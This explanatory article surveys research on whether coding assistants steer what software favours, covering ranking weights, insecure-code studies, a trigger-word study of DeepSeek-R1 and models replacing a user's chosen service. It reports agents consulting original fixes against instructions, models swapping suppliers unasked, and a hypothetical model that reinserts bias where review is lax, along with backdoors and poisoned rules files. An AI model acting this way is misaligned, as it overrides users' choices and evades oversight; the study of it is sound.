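# Can coding assistants steer the goals of the software they help write?

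## What does it mean for a coding assistant to steer a program's objective?

A coding assistant is a language model that writes or edits code for a software developer. Well-known examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The simplest assistants complete the line a developer is typing, while more advanced ones take a request in plain English, work through a project's files and return a finished change. Much of the code they write is routine and either works or doesn't, but some of it determines what a program favours, such as which products a shop shows first or whether the newsletter box on a form starts out ticked. Such code can run perfectly and still favour something nobody asked for. The question is whether coding assistants push programs in such directions, and who is responsible when they do.

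### From a request to working code

Language models learn code much as they learn prose, by prediction. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey from Beihang University, Alibaba, ByteDance and more than twenty other institutions, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a large body of text and public code to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it; that is, it learns the probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Many code models are also trained to fill a gap using the text on both sides, which helps them complete code in the middle of a file. In post-training, the model's makers train it on requests paired with good answers, and often add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward outputs that earn a high reward. The model therefore starts each job with a strong tendency to write typical code,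 plus whatever habits earned reward, but no stage of training covers what one particular shop wants from its search page.

In code completion, the tool gathers the code around the cursor and snippets from other open files, sends them to the model and displays the output as a suggestion. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, no suggestion enters the file until the developer accepts it.

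A coding agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. A wrapper program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a closing message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The wrapper carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model stops requesting tools. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and its main product is edited code on the developer's machine.

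The prompt includes text the developer didn't write. Codex inserts messages about permissions, project instructions and the local environment before the user's request, and some of them have higher priority than anything the user types. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a saved change, may come from text that the wrapper adds. That example is harmless, but it shows that an assistant can write code according to instructions the developer never saw.

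Instructions also leave some questions open. A request to find the smallest number in a list, for example, leaves open whether the program may reorder the list. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, points out that a model has to resolve such questions to produce any code, and that nothing in the code marks where it did so. Mitsui built 40 tasks, each with one open question and two reference programs that differed only in how they resolved it, and had three models write 600 test suites for them. In 42.7% of the suites, no test distinguished the two programs.

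When a request is open to interpretation, asking a model several times often fails to bring out the alternatives. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled programs repeatedly for the same request from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, ran them on the same inputs and grouped the ones that behaved alike. Often all the programs fell into a single group that was wrong. For example, when asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text, the models kept writing programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. The programs agreed on a wrong behavior in about 3% of tasks in HumanEval, over 10% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, three standard sets of programming problems. When the requests in MBPP were deliberately vague, the rate could exceed 50%.

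The models date from 2025 and the tasks are short exercises, so the percentages may not apply to current agents, but the pattern matters more. If a model always resolves an open choice the same way, everyone who leaves that choice to it gets the same answer. The answer also depends partly on which model they use. Mitsui cites the Orchid benchmark, in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two from different models did so on 57%.

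Developers can close the gaps themselves with some extra effort. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people build small Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", a phrase that leaves the exact hours undecided. A light template (goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria) cut failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. A template that also required people to specify prohibited behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules cut them by 47.2%. People who specified none of these extra requirements overestimated the correctness of their code by about 23 percentage points, so they weren't noticing the gaps they left.

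Agents can also ask clients what they want. *SWE-Clar* (2026) grades nine recent models on how well they draw out a client's missing requirements over 100 tasks. However, Mitsui notes that in Richter and Papadakis's experiments, a single round of clarification raised the rate of settled wrong readings to between 37% and 77% on the vaguer MBPP tasks. The questions came from differences among the model's attempts, which could miss the point that mattered.

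### Where a program keeps its objective

A program's objective is whatever its scoring formulas, weights, metrics, defaults and choices of supplier favour. Ranking functions, which score items and sort them by score, are the clearest example. After Twitter published its recommendation code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each tweet, trained models estimate the probability that a given user will like it, reply to it, retweet it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks tweets by the total.

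Data can prove the probability estimates wrong, but not the weights, because someone at the company chose how much a reply is worth next to a like. X, as Twitter is now called, still works this way. Social Media Today reported in 2026 that X values a repost at around 1 point and a like at 0.5, and penalizes posts that people seem likely to report or mute.

Narayanan noticed that the published code did not include the weights. Twitter adjusted them so often that it stored them separately, so a person who reviewed only the code would have missed them. The code did contain a rule that multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Narayanan cautioned that this did not mean two to four times the audience, because the effect of a score depends on how users respond to what they see. It is therefore hard to predict how large an edit's effect will be from the size of the edit.

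Weights are only one of the places to look.

| Where the objective sits | Example | A change that leaves the program running |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | How much profit counts in a shop's ranking | 0.1 becomes 0.3 |
| Loss or reward function | What a delivery forecaster pays, in training, for each kind of error | Early and late arrivals now cost the same |
| Metric | The number that picks the winner of an experiment | Clicks replace completed purchases |
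| Threshold | The fraud score above which a shop blocks a payment | 0.7 becomes 0.9 |
| Default | The newsletter box on a sign-up form | It starts out ticked |
| Supplier | The company whose service sends the shop's email | One company's service replaces another's |

Take the shop's ranking. The developer and the owner have agreed on a formula in which every input runs from 0 to 1 and margin stands for the profit on a product:

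score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.3 × rating + 0.1 × margin

Product A has relevance 0.9, rating 0.8 and margin 0.2, and scores 0.80. Product B has relevance 0.7, rating 0.7 and margin 0.9, and scores 0.72, so A ranks first. The developer then asks an agent to tidy up the ranking module, and the new version weights relevance at 0.5, rating at 0.2 and margin at 0.3. A now scores 0.67 and B scores 0.76, so B, which is more profitable for the shop, moves to the top.

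A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking. A leads B by 0.2 on relevance and 0.1 on rating but trails by 0.7 on margin, so A stays ahead only while 0.2 × (relevance weight) + 0.1 × (rating weight) exceeds 0.7 × (margin weight). The two sides are 0.15 and 0.07 under the agreed weights, but 0.12 and 0.21 under the new ones, which puts B ahead. If relevance keeps twice the weight of rating and the three weights add up to 1, B overtakes A once the margin weight passes about 0.19.

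Both versions pass the usual tests for a ranking, which check that the list runs from the highest score to the lowest and that no product is missing. To tell the versions apart, a test would have to specify the weights or require A to rank above B. In a shop where profit should not count at all, a counterfactual test could also distinguish them by changing only a product's margin and checking that its rank stays the same.

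An edit like this is an objective-level change, meaning that it alters what a program favours while the program still runs correctly and may pass its tests. The same can happen in new code, when a developer asks for a ranking "by relevance and rating, with some weight on profit" and the model chooses the weights. Steering is a systematic push on a program's objective that the developer did not ask for, whether or not anyone intended it, so a single such change is not enough. For example, a model is steering if it leans toward margin across many shops, but not if its weight on margin varies erratically, say from 0.3 one day to 0.05 the next.

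### The boundary cases

As a working test, a change is objective-level if the developer, once told of it, would call it unrequested and material. How the change is presented matters, because few people can picture what 0.3 on margin does. Mitsui's method is to build two programs that differ in one decision, find an input on which they disagree, and show the person both results. In the shop example, the developer would see the page with A on top beside the page with B on top. The method produced an input that isolated the intended decision for 85% of the open points on one model and 90% on another.

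The test is limited because a hired programmer and the shop's owner may answer differently, and because people get used to whatever is already running. It also leaves out the customers. If the owner wants profit to come first and the assistant writes the program that way, this doesn't count as steering under the test, even if customers dislike the result.

**Security flaws.** A security flaw lets somebody do what the program is supposed to prevent. Suppose an agent instructed to speed up checkout also raises the fraud threshold in the table from 0.7 to 0.9. This is an objective-level change with a security cost, because it shifts the balance between stopping fraud and sparing honest customers. More stolen cards get through, but no attacker has found a way around the check. The program still scores every payment and blocks the ones it is coded to block, so a scanner that looks for known flaws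 would not detect the change. If the agent had instead made the program skip the check whenever the country field was empty, that would be a security flaw, because anyone could avoid the check by leaving the field blank.

**Ordinary bugs.** Suppose the new ranking code reads ratings on a scale of 0 to 5 where the formula expects 0 to 1. A barely relevant product with a perfect rating (relevance 0.2, rating 1.0, margin 0.2) should score 0.44, far below B's 0.72. With the mistake, it scores 1.64 and passes B, which scores 1.56. The developer would certainly call this change unrequested and material, but it isn't steering, because steering also requires that the program still run correctly. This code fails to compute its own formula, and no shop would defend the result as a policy, whereas many would deliberately choose a weight of 0.3 on margin. If the same mistake repeatedly favored the same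 party, though, it would start to look like something other than a bug.

Knowing that the model could have given the right answer does little to show whether it changed the program's objective. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which an agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement, then commits to another that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, suggests one cause for a similar lapse with unstated requirements: rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour the tests leave out, so an agent may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway. Either lapse can still produce a plain bug, and the result is an objective-level change only if the program works and now favours something else.

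If a request doesn't say how to order products with tied scores, any rule the assistant picks is unrequested, including putting the more profitable product first. Whether the choice is material depends on how often it applies. If a shop scores products to four decimal places, ties are rare and most developers wouldn't mind. If it rounds scores to one decimal place, ties are common and the tie-break determines much of the page's order. The same line of code can therefore be a legitimate design choice in one shop and a change to the program's objective in another.

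### Three sources of steering

A coding assistant can push a program's objective in a particular direction because of patterns in its training data. GitHub acknowledges that Copilot's training data may contain biases that the tool perpetuates, and that its suggestions may favor certain programming languages and styles. If most of the public code for shops in the training data gives profit a lot of weight, the model will probably write code that does the same when the request doesn't specify the weighting, even if nobody intended that.

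A company that makes or resells the assistant, or an attacker, can also make it steer deliberately. The easiest way is through the text given to the model. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, singles out the rules files that many projects keep for their agents. These files "silently steer every future generation", and a malicious contributor, or the agent itself, can rewrite them. Someone can also build the steering into the model through its training.

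This worry is older than language models. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, which was printed in August 1984 (Coffee, 2004, *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*). Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described tampering with a compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary form a machine runs. The altered compiler recognised the Unix login program and translated it so that it would accept a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own.

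Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this alteration, so Thompson added a second. The C compiler is written in C, and each version compiles the next. The second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the result and removed the alterations from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a corrupt compiler, which produced a corrupt login program, with "no trace in source anywhere".

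The parallel with Thompson's compiler is loose in two respects. His change added a backdoor without altering the program's objective, and it couldn't be seen in the source code, whereas a reviewer can read the weights a coding assistant writes into an objective. But the assistant's work is harder to check in another way. A compiler's output should do what the source code says, so an inspector can compare the two, but "some weight on profit" doesn't specify what the weight should be. Thompson also remarked that a compiler that mistranslates a program by accident has a bug, while one that does so deliberately contains a Trojan horse. The translated program would be the same in both cases.

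The third possibility is that a model acts on aims of its own. For example, an agent might write the rule for which AI model handles a company's support requests and make it favour copies of itself, although no one gave it that goal and nothing in its training data favours that rule. This claim is much stronger than the other two, and a lopsided weight is far from enough to establish it.

The first step in telling these sources apart is to show that there is a push. Richter and Papadakis give a formula for the number of identical samples needed to conclude that a model has settled on one reading: k = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up. With δ and ε both set to 0.05, 59 samples in a row with the same behaviour give 95% confidence that any other behaviour would appear less than 5% of the time. Detecting a weaker tendency, one that doesn't show up in every sample, requires a different calculation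 and a fair comparison, such as the same request with the beneficiary's name changed.

The easiest next step is to run the model without its system prompt and rules files. If the lean disappears, it came from that text, which someone can read. If it remains, it is in the model. An inherited habit should then be broad, follow what is common in public code, and appear in other makers' models trained on similar code. A push that someone trained in is more likely to be narrow, with an identifiable beneficiary or a particular cue that triggers it. None of these signs is conclusive. Someone careful could spread the push through ordinary-looking training examples, in which case only records of how the model was trained would show whether it was deliberate.

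The key evidence that a model has aims of its own would be that it adapts how it biases a program, since a habit would just repeat the same change. If a reviewer restored the agreed weights, for example, the model should reintroduce the bias elsewhere, such as in the tie-break rule. The bias should also be smaller when the code is likely to be read closely. But someone could train a model to behave this way, so an investigator would still have to rule that out.

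Even simpler cases can be hard to classify, because the same line of code could have different causes. A model with a provider bias, a systematic preference for certain companies' services, may keep choosing its maker's cloud platform because public tutorials use it, because the maker wanted the business, or because the maker noticed the habit and left it alone.

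## What have studies of insecure code suggestions established?

Researchers have measured security flaws in assistant-written code since 2021, and their findings are the closest thing to a long record of assistants putting something in a program that nobody asked for. As with objective-level changes, code with security flaws usually runs, and the developer may never look at the line responsible. Flaws are much easier to count, though. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each type of flaw a number. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a command on its database.

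### The Copilot experiments

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot during its technical preview. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap that a naive programmer might fill with a known weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. They checked the results with GitHub's CodeQL scanner, and by hand where the scanner wasn't sufficient. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable for 24 of the 54 unfinished programs in the main batch.

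The 40% applies to gaps that the researchers chose because they invite a mistake. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites another team's finding of certain weaknesses in only around 2% of Copilot's output on HumanEval, whose exercises have little to do with security. However, Pearce and colleagues looked for just one weakness per scenario, so the 40% leaves out any others. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25% as Copilot changed.

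A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for steering. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot one task, removing an email address from a subscription database, and varied details of the surrounding file. With the original file, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When the file named a well-known Python developer as its author, 4 of 25 were. When it named Pearce instead, 11 of 24 were, and when it had misspelled words throughout, 13 of 23 were. These samples are too small to support much, and even the gap between 6 and 11 could easily be chance. Nearby code had a much larger effect. After the researchers added a safe database function to the file, none of 18 completions was vulnerable; after they added an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. Copilot produces the most likely continuation of a file, which for careless code is more careless code.

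Current agents still reproduce vulnerabilities from surrounding code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In real C and C++ projects, the insecure version lowered the share of working, secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average. The effect was far weaker when agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated finished ones, where insecure neighbours lowered the share by 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. Neighbours whose flaws were of a kind that the new code couldn't contain made little difference, so context mattered mainly when it offered a pattern to copy.

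When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these flaws. When asked to explain their choices, the agents attributed them to other code in the project in 76.5% of cases, although a model's later explanation may not give the real cause.

### From suggestions to finished programs

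A developer can reject or rewrite what an assistant suggests, so two groups of researchers studied people as well as models.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 47 people, mostly students, wrote short programs. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex and 14 could not; everyone could search the web. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks the researchers analysed. In the database task, 36% of the assisted group left the program open to SQL injection, against 7% of the others. In the task of signing a message cryptographically, 3% of the assisted group wrote a secure solution, against 21% of the others.

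The signing task resembles a choice of supplier, because the usual mistake, unsafe randomness, came directly from the software library that participants used. Those who avoided the mistake often used a library that the assistant was unlikely to choose. Perry and colleagues suggest that the model's training data may explain the assistant's preference.

The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each one moves its percentages by about seven points. A regression that pooled the tasks and controlled for experience put the assisted group's odds of a secure answer at about half those of the unassisted group, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.056). The task in C showed no clear difference in overall security, although the assisted group was significantly more likely to make integer overflow mistakes, in which a number grows too large for the space that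 holds it. In all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, higher trust in the assistant went with less secure answers. In a task about restricting access to files, people with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, while those with secure answers gave it 1.5.

Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, and half the students had suggestions from a Codex model. Automated scanners made too many errors in checking the programs, so three researchers reviewed the code together without knowing who had written it. Severe flaws per line of code were on average up to 22% less common in the assisted group.

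Sandoval and colleagues' results suggest no clear difference in security between the assisted and unassisted groups. They tested whether they could rule out a rate of security bugs per line more than 10% above the unassisted group's. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly couldn't for those that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group averaged slightly more when severe flaws were counted per function, 2.21 against 2.09. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* mistakes the study's best-known figure, the 10% margin the researchers chose for their test, for a finding that assistance causes 10% more security bugs.

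A model that writes many flaws can make little difference partly because people write them too. In the assisted group, students had typed 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's code was about as bad as theirs. Pearce and colleagues counted flaws in a model's output, whereas Sandoval and colleagues compared the number of flaws in code written with and without the model. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, stresses that "no worse than control" doesn't mean safe.

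People also filter suggestions, but not very well. Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error through the work of 24 students who used a coding assistant. For 17 of them, the error appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their file. One student received 69 suggestions containing the error, accepted five and handed in a program with four copies of it. The students' code also influenced the suggestions. When a student made the mistake first, the model usually went on to suggest it again.

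The choice of task probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Sandoval notes that programmers make so many errors in C, with or without help, that these can hide an assistant's effect, and that the result could reverse for web code. This partly fits Perry and colleagues' results, where the assisted group wrote less secure code in all four Python and JavaScript tasks but not clearly so in the C task. Both studies used early completion models that had not been tampered with, whereas a later user study tested assistants that gave poisoned suggestions. When an agent writes a whole change and the developer edits little of it, the model's raw output should be a better guide to the shipped code than it was in 2022.

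### Failure rates in 2026

Current models write working code far more often than secure code, but estimates of the failure rate differ enormously.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% in July, almost unchanged over four rounds of tests and more than 100 models. Veracode sells security testing and scans the code with its own tool. In its full report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, GPT-5.5 reached 68%, while six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%.

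Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, reached a more encouraging conclusion by following seven families of models through successive releases. They collected 380,800 programs from 32 models, tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but some working code was still insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% of programs worked but failed the security test, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 28% did. Some old weaknesses also returned. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro again wrote code that lets an attacker's input run as a program, a weakness that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated. Veracode may see a stall because an average over a changing set of models can stay flat while individual families improve.

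Agents that work in real projects score much lower. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. One agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions in 57% of tasks and secure ones in 11.8%. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), a study for Endor Labs, another security vendor, ran the same benchmark on commercial agents. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code in 84.4% of tasks, but the code also passed the security tests in only 7.8% of tasks. Compagna discarded many results because agents had looked up the original fix in the project's history, against instructions. One combination of agent and model did so in 163 of 200 tasks.

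*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad test. In its 450 tasks, agents rebuild parts of software that contained known vulnerabilities, following instructions that never mention security. The six agents tested produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, producing code that worked and was secure for 25.1% of the tasks. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One of those models helped write the benchmark and was also tested on it, but it ranked in the middle.

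| Tested by | What the model writes | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode | A function | 56% on average (security alone) |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | A function | 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Compagna | A feature in a real Python project | 17.3% for the best agent |
| Wu and colleagues | Anything from a function to a whole module | 25.1% for the best agent |

Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests. On BaxBench, which asks for complete web backends and attacks them, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found that 61% of Claude Opus 4.5's programs were correct and secure. In Compagna's tests of Claude Code with the same model, the figure was 10.1%. The harshest benchmarks, like the original Copilot experiment, use tasks where programmers are known to make mistakes. They show that agents regularly make the same mistakes when nobody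 mentions security, but they don't measure the share of all agent-written code that is unsafe.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the trigger words

None of these rates shows bias for or against anyone in particular. A study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 comes closer because it varied who the code was for.

For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They varied the customer described in the system prompt, so that in one version the code was "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times under each of 121 such configurations, which produced 30,250 responses. They ran DeepSeek's downloadable model directly, so no filter in the company's app could have affected the code. A second language model scored every response for vulnerability.

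CrowdStrike found that about 19% of responses were vulnerable when the prompt had no added description, compared with 27.2% when it described an industrial control system "based in Tibet". It summarised its results as an increase of "up to 50%", which is a relative figure. In the Tibet case, the relative increase is (27.2 − 19) / 19, or about 43%, which amounts to about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

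The difference may be real, but the published evidence for it is fairly weak. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses and all the responses are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but with 120 configurations to compare against the baseline, about six should pass the usual 5% threshold even if the descriptions had no effect. CrowdStrike says that several descriptions had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons, and it gives a rate for only one trigger, Tibet.

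Six of the eight geopolitical phrases on CrowdStrike's list concerned topics that are sensitive in China, so a chance result among the eight would probably have involved one of those topics. The link to sensitive topics is therefore weak evidence against chance.

The scoring is another source of doubt. A model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and its verdicts matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled responses. Random errors would tend to make a real difference harder to detect rather than create one. But if a word like "Tibet" in the code or its comments influenced the model's verdicts, the scoring itself could have produced the effect.

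Other observations make a political influence more plausible. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive and a full plan for the code, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike also repeatedly asked the model for a website for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe flaws. One hashed passwords properly but left its administration panel open to anyone. Versions for a football fan club had milder flaws. This follow-up test used one elaborate prompt full of triggers, so it is more useful as an illustration of the effect than as a measurement of it.

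CrowdStrike suggests this may be a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have led the model to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. Someone could instead have deliberately trained the model to write worse code for certain groups, and researchers have built planted triggers of that kind, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely here.

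CrowdStrike links this to emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without disclosing it and found that the models also gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. In CrowdStrike's case, the effect would have to run the other way, from political training to bad code, so the earlier result makes CrowdStrike's explanation possible but does not show that it is right.

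There are more ordinary possible explanations. If a model often refuses to help Falun Gong, the same tendency might make its code worse when it doesn't refuse. Or an industrial control system in Tibet may be an unusual subject for a system prompt, and unusual prompts may produce worse code, as misspellings seemed to with Copilot. CrowdStrike's list didn't include a rarely mentioned but uncontroversial place, such as Bhutan, which would have been a good control. CrowdStrike also published the Western models' flaw rates only for prompts without trigger words, so it's unclear whether "Tibet" affects them too.

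CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in findings that make AI-written code look risky. Its numbers may still be right, but an independent replication with better controls would be very useful.

### How far the comparison with objectives goes

Context can change code without any sign to the developer, and this is the lesson that carries over best. The evidence is strong when the context is similar code and weaker when it is an irrelevant phrase. In the shop from the previous section, an agent that finds an old ranking function with a heavy weight on profit might well copy that weight into a new one. We can only guess whether it would also choose a different weight for a shop in Tibet. These studies counted flaws and did not examine weights.

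Wu and colleagues' results suggest that objectives may be the harder case. The six agents produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, which careful programmers habitually prevent with a check on the spot. They did worse when security depended on a policy that the instructions left out: 18.3% for who may do what, 14.6% for which inputs to reject, 2.4% for which addresses the server may contact and 0.7% for which data a response may reveal. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate from about 25% to 46%, but the rates for addresses and data stayed near the bottom. A general instruction to be careful can't supply information that only the owner has. An instruction to "respect the shop's priorities" would presumably fail in the same way, since it doesn't tell the agent what they are.

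The comparison with insecure code is limited because mistakes in a program's goals are harder to define. Pearce and colleagues chose SQL injection for their prompt experiment because code is either vulnerable to it or not, with "no grey zone". A researcher can test for it by sending the program a malicious input and seeing whether the attack works. No such test can show that profit should have a weight of 0.1 rather than 0.3, and no catalogue lists 0.3 as an error. The right weight depends on what the developer and the owner agreed.

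Scanners are far from perfect even at finding security flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and people found it in 73.84%. The weakness was still a matter of fact, whether or not the scanner found it. Library makers can also rule out some flaws in advance. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models failed to verify signed tokens properly in 73% of working Go programs but only 4% of working Python ones, where the usual library won't decode a token until the programmer names an algorithm. A library could likewise force a developer to state a weight, but it couldn't determine which weight was right.

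Some security decisions are matters of judgement. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, programs written to stricter security requirements sometimes failed ordinary tests because they enforced rules that the task did not require. One rejected passwords shorter than eight characters. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the owner wants, as does how much weight to put on profit.

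Still, researchers would need to compare many programs to detect steering, although they can prove most flaws from just one. CrowdStrike's design would suit this comparison if they used average weights instead of flaw rates. They wouldn't need to know the correct weight, because a consistent difference between two otherwise identical requests would show that something is shifting the weight.

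## Do coding assistants favour their makers' products?

A program's choice of supplier is easier to study than its weights, because code that calls a company's service usually names the company. Researchers can give a model a task that several services could handle, such as turning speech into text, and count how often its answers name each company. A model that favours one company's services has a provider bias. This is also a vertical integration bias if the company is the model's own maker or a close partner. A Google model that kept choosing Amazon's services would have only a provider bias.

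### Which companies the models of 2024 chose

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that controlled smart-home devices by voice. The program used Dragonfly, an open-source tool, and was missing a few lines. Gemini rewrote it to use Google's speech recognition, a paid service that the request hadn't mentioned. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same request, fixed only the bug.

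To find out how common this was, they generated 17,014 prompts covering 30 scenarios, such as translation and payment processing, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models returned 591,083 valid responses. Some prompts asked for a program from scratch. Others supplied a program that already used one company's service and asked the model to change it, for example by debugging it or translating it into Java.

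For the programs written from scratch, Zhang and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Let n be the number of providers in a scenario and xᵢ the number of programs that use provider i, counting from the least used provider to the most used. Then:

GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Suppose ten companies offer a service and a model writes 100 programs. If it uses each company ten times, the index is 0. If it uses one company 86 times, another 6 times and the remaining eight once each, the numerator is 800, and dividing by 10 × 100 gives 0.80. The median in the study was also 0.80, so heavy concentration was typical. Speech recognition had the highest average, at 0.91. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs.

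The index's maximum for n companies is (n − 1)/n, or 0.9 for ten, so scores from scenarios with different numbers of companies aren't strictly comparable. The bigger problem is that it doesn't measure who benefits. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on sending email because 80.4% of its programs used SMTP, an open standard that no company owns.

Google's Gemini showed some sign of favouritism in the 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service. It favoured Google in 8 of them, while most of the models favoured Amazon more often than they favoured Google. Llama 3.1, which Meta makes, also leaned toward Google, so Gemini's preference could have come from something other than its maker's interests.

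### Replacing a service the user had chosen

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often models replaced a service used in the prompt's code with another company's. This happened in 2.00% of queries, or 11,582 times. The rate, which they call the modification ratio, ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most replacements happened when the model was debugging or translating a program, which often involves rewriting it. When the model was adding tests or new functions, the rate was 0.3%.

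A replacement rate of 2% is low for a single request but could add up over thousands, and these users had already chosen a provider. Not every replacement looks like favouritism. Google was the most common new provider but received only 14.9% of the replacements. The highest replacement rate, 12.1%, was in data visualisation, where models often swapped a paid service for a free library.

One of the paper's examples is fairly easy to defend. GPT-4o was asked to remove dead code from an image compressor and also removed a call to Google's cloud service. The program compressed the image with a local library and used Google's service only to derive a quality setting, in a rather odd way, so many programmers would have made the same cut. Another example is harder to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to debug a program that used IBM's translation service, and it rebuilt the program to use Google's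 instead.

Zhang and colleagues also tested instructions that might prevent replacement. Replacement rates in this test started far higher, at 25.3% to 38.6% before any instruction was added, because the researchers aimed to take half of the 200 prompts from those that had already triggered a replacement. The results are useful for comparing the instructions but don't show how often replacement happens.

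Averaged over the seven models, the rate in this test was 29.9% with no added instruction. Specific instructions about the service reduced it. Adding "Please do not change the service in the code" lowered it to 19.9%, and naming the service and provider to use lowered it to 10.0%. A general request to answer from "a fair and objective perspective" raised it to 43.6%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the rise, but the appeal to fairness probably wasn't the cause, because an instruction to answer quickly had about the same effect.

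For new programs, the only remedy that clearly reduced concentration was asking for five versions, each using a different supplier. This lowered the Gini index by about 0.10, but it requires someone to read all five versions.

The paper's best-known figure, 87%, comes from a study of 50 people with at least two years of experience in software or research. Each person judged two sets of requests and responses in which a model had replaced the service, and 87% of the votes rated the response acceptable. Zhang and colleagues present this as 87% of participants failing to notice the change. But the figure is a share of votes, not of participants, and a person could notice a replacement and still accept it. The study also had no comparison group of responses that kept the service.

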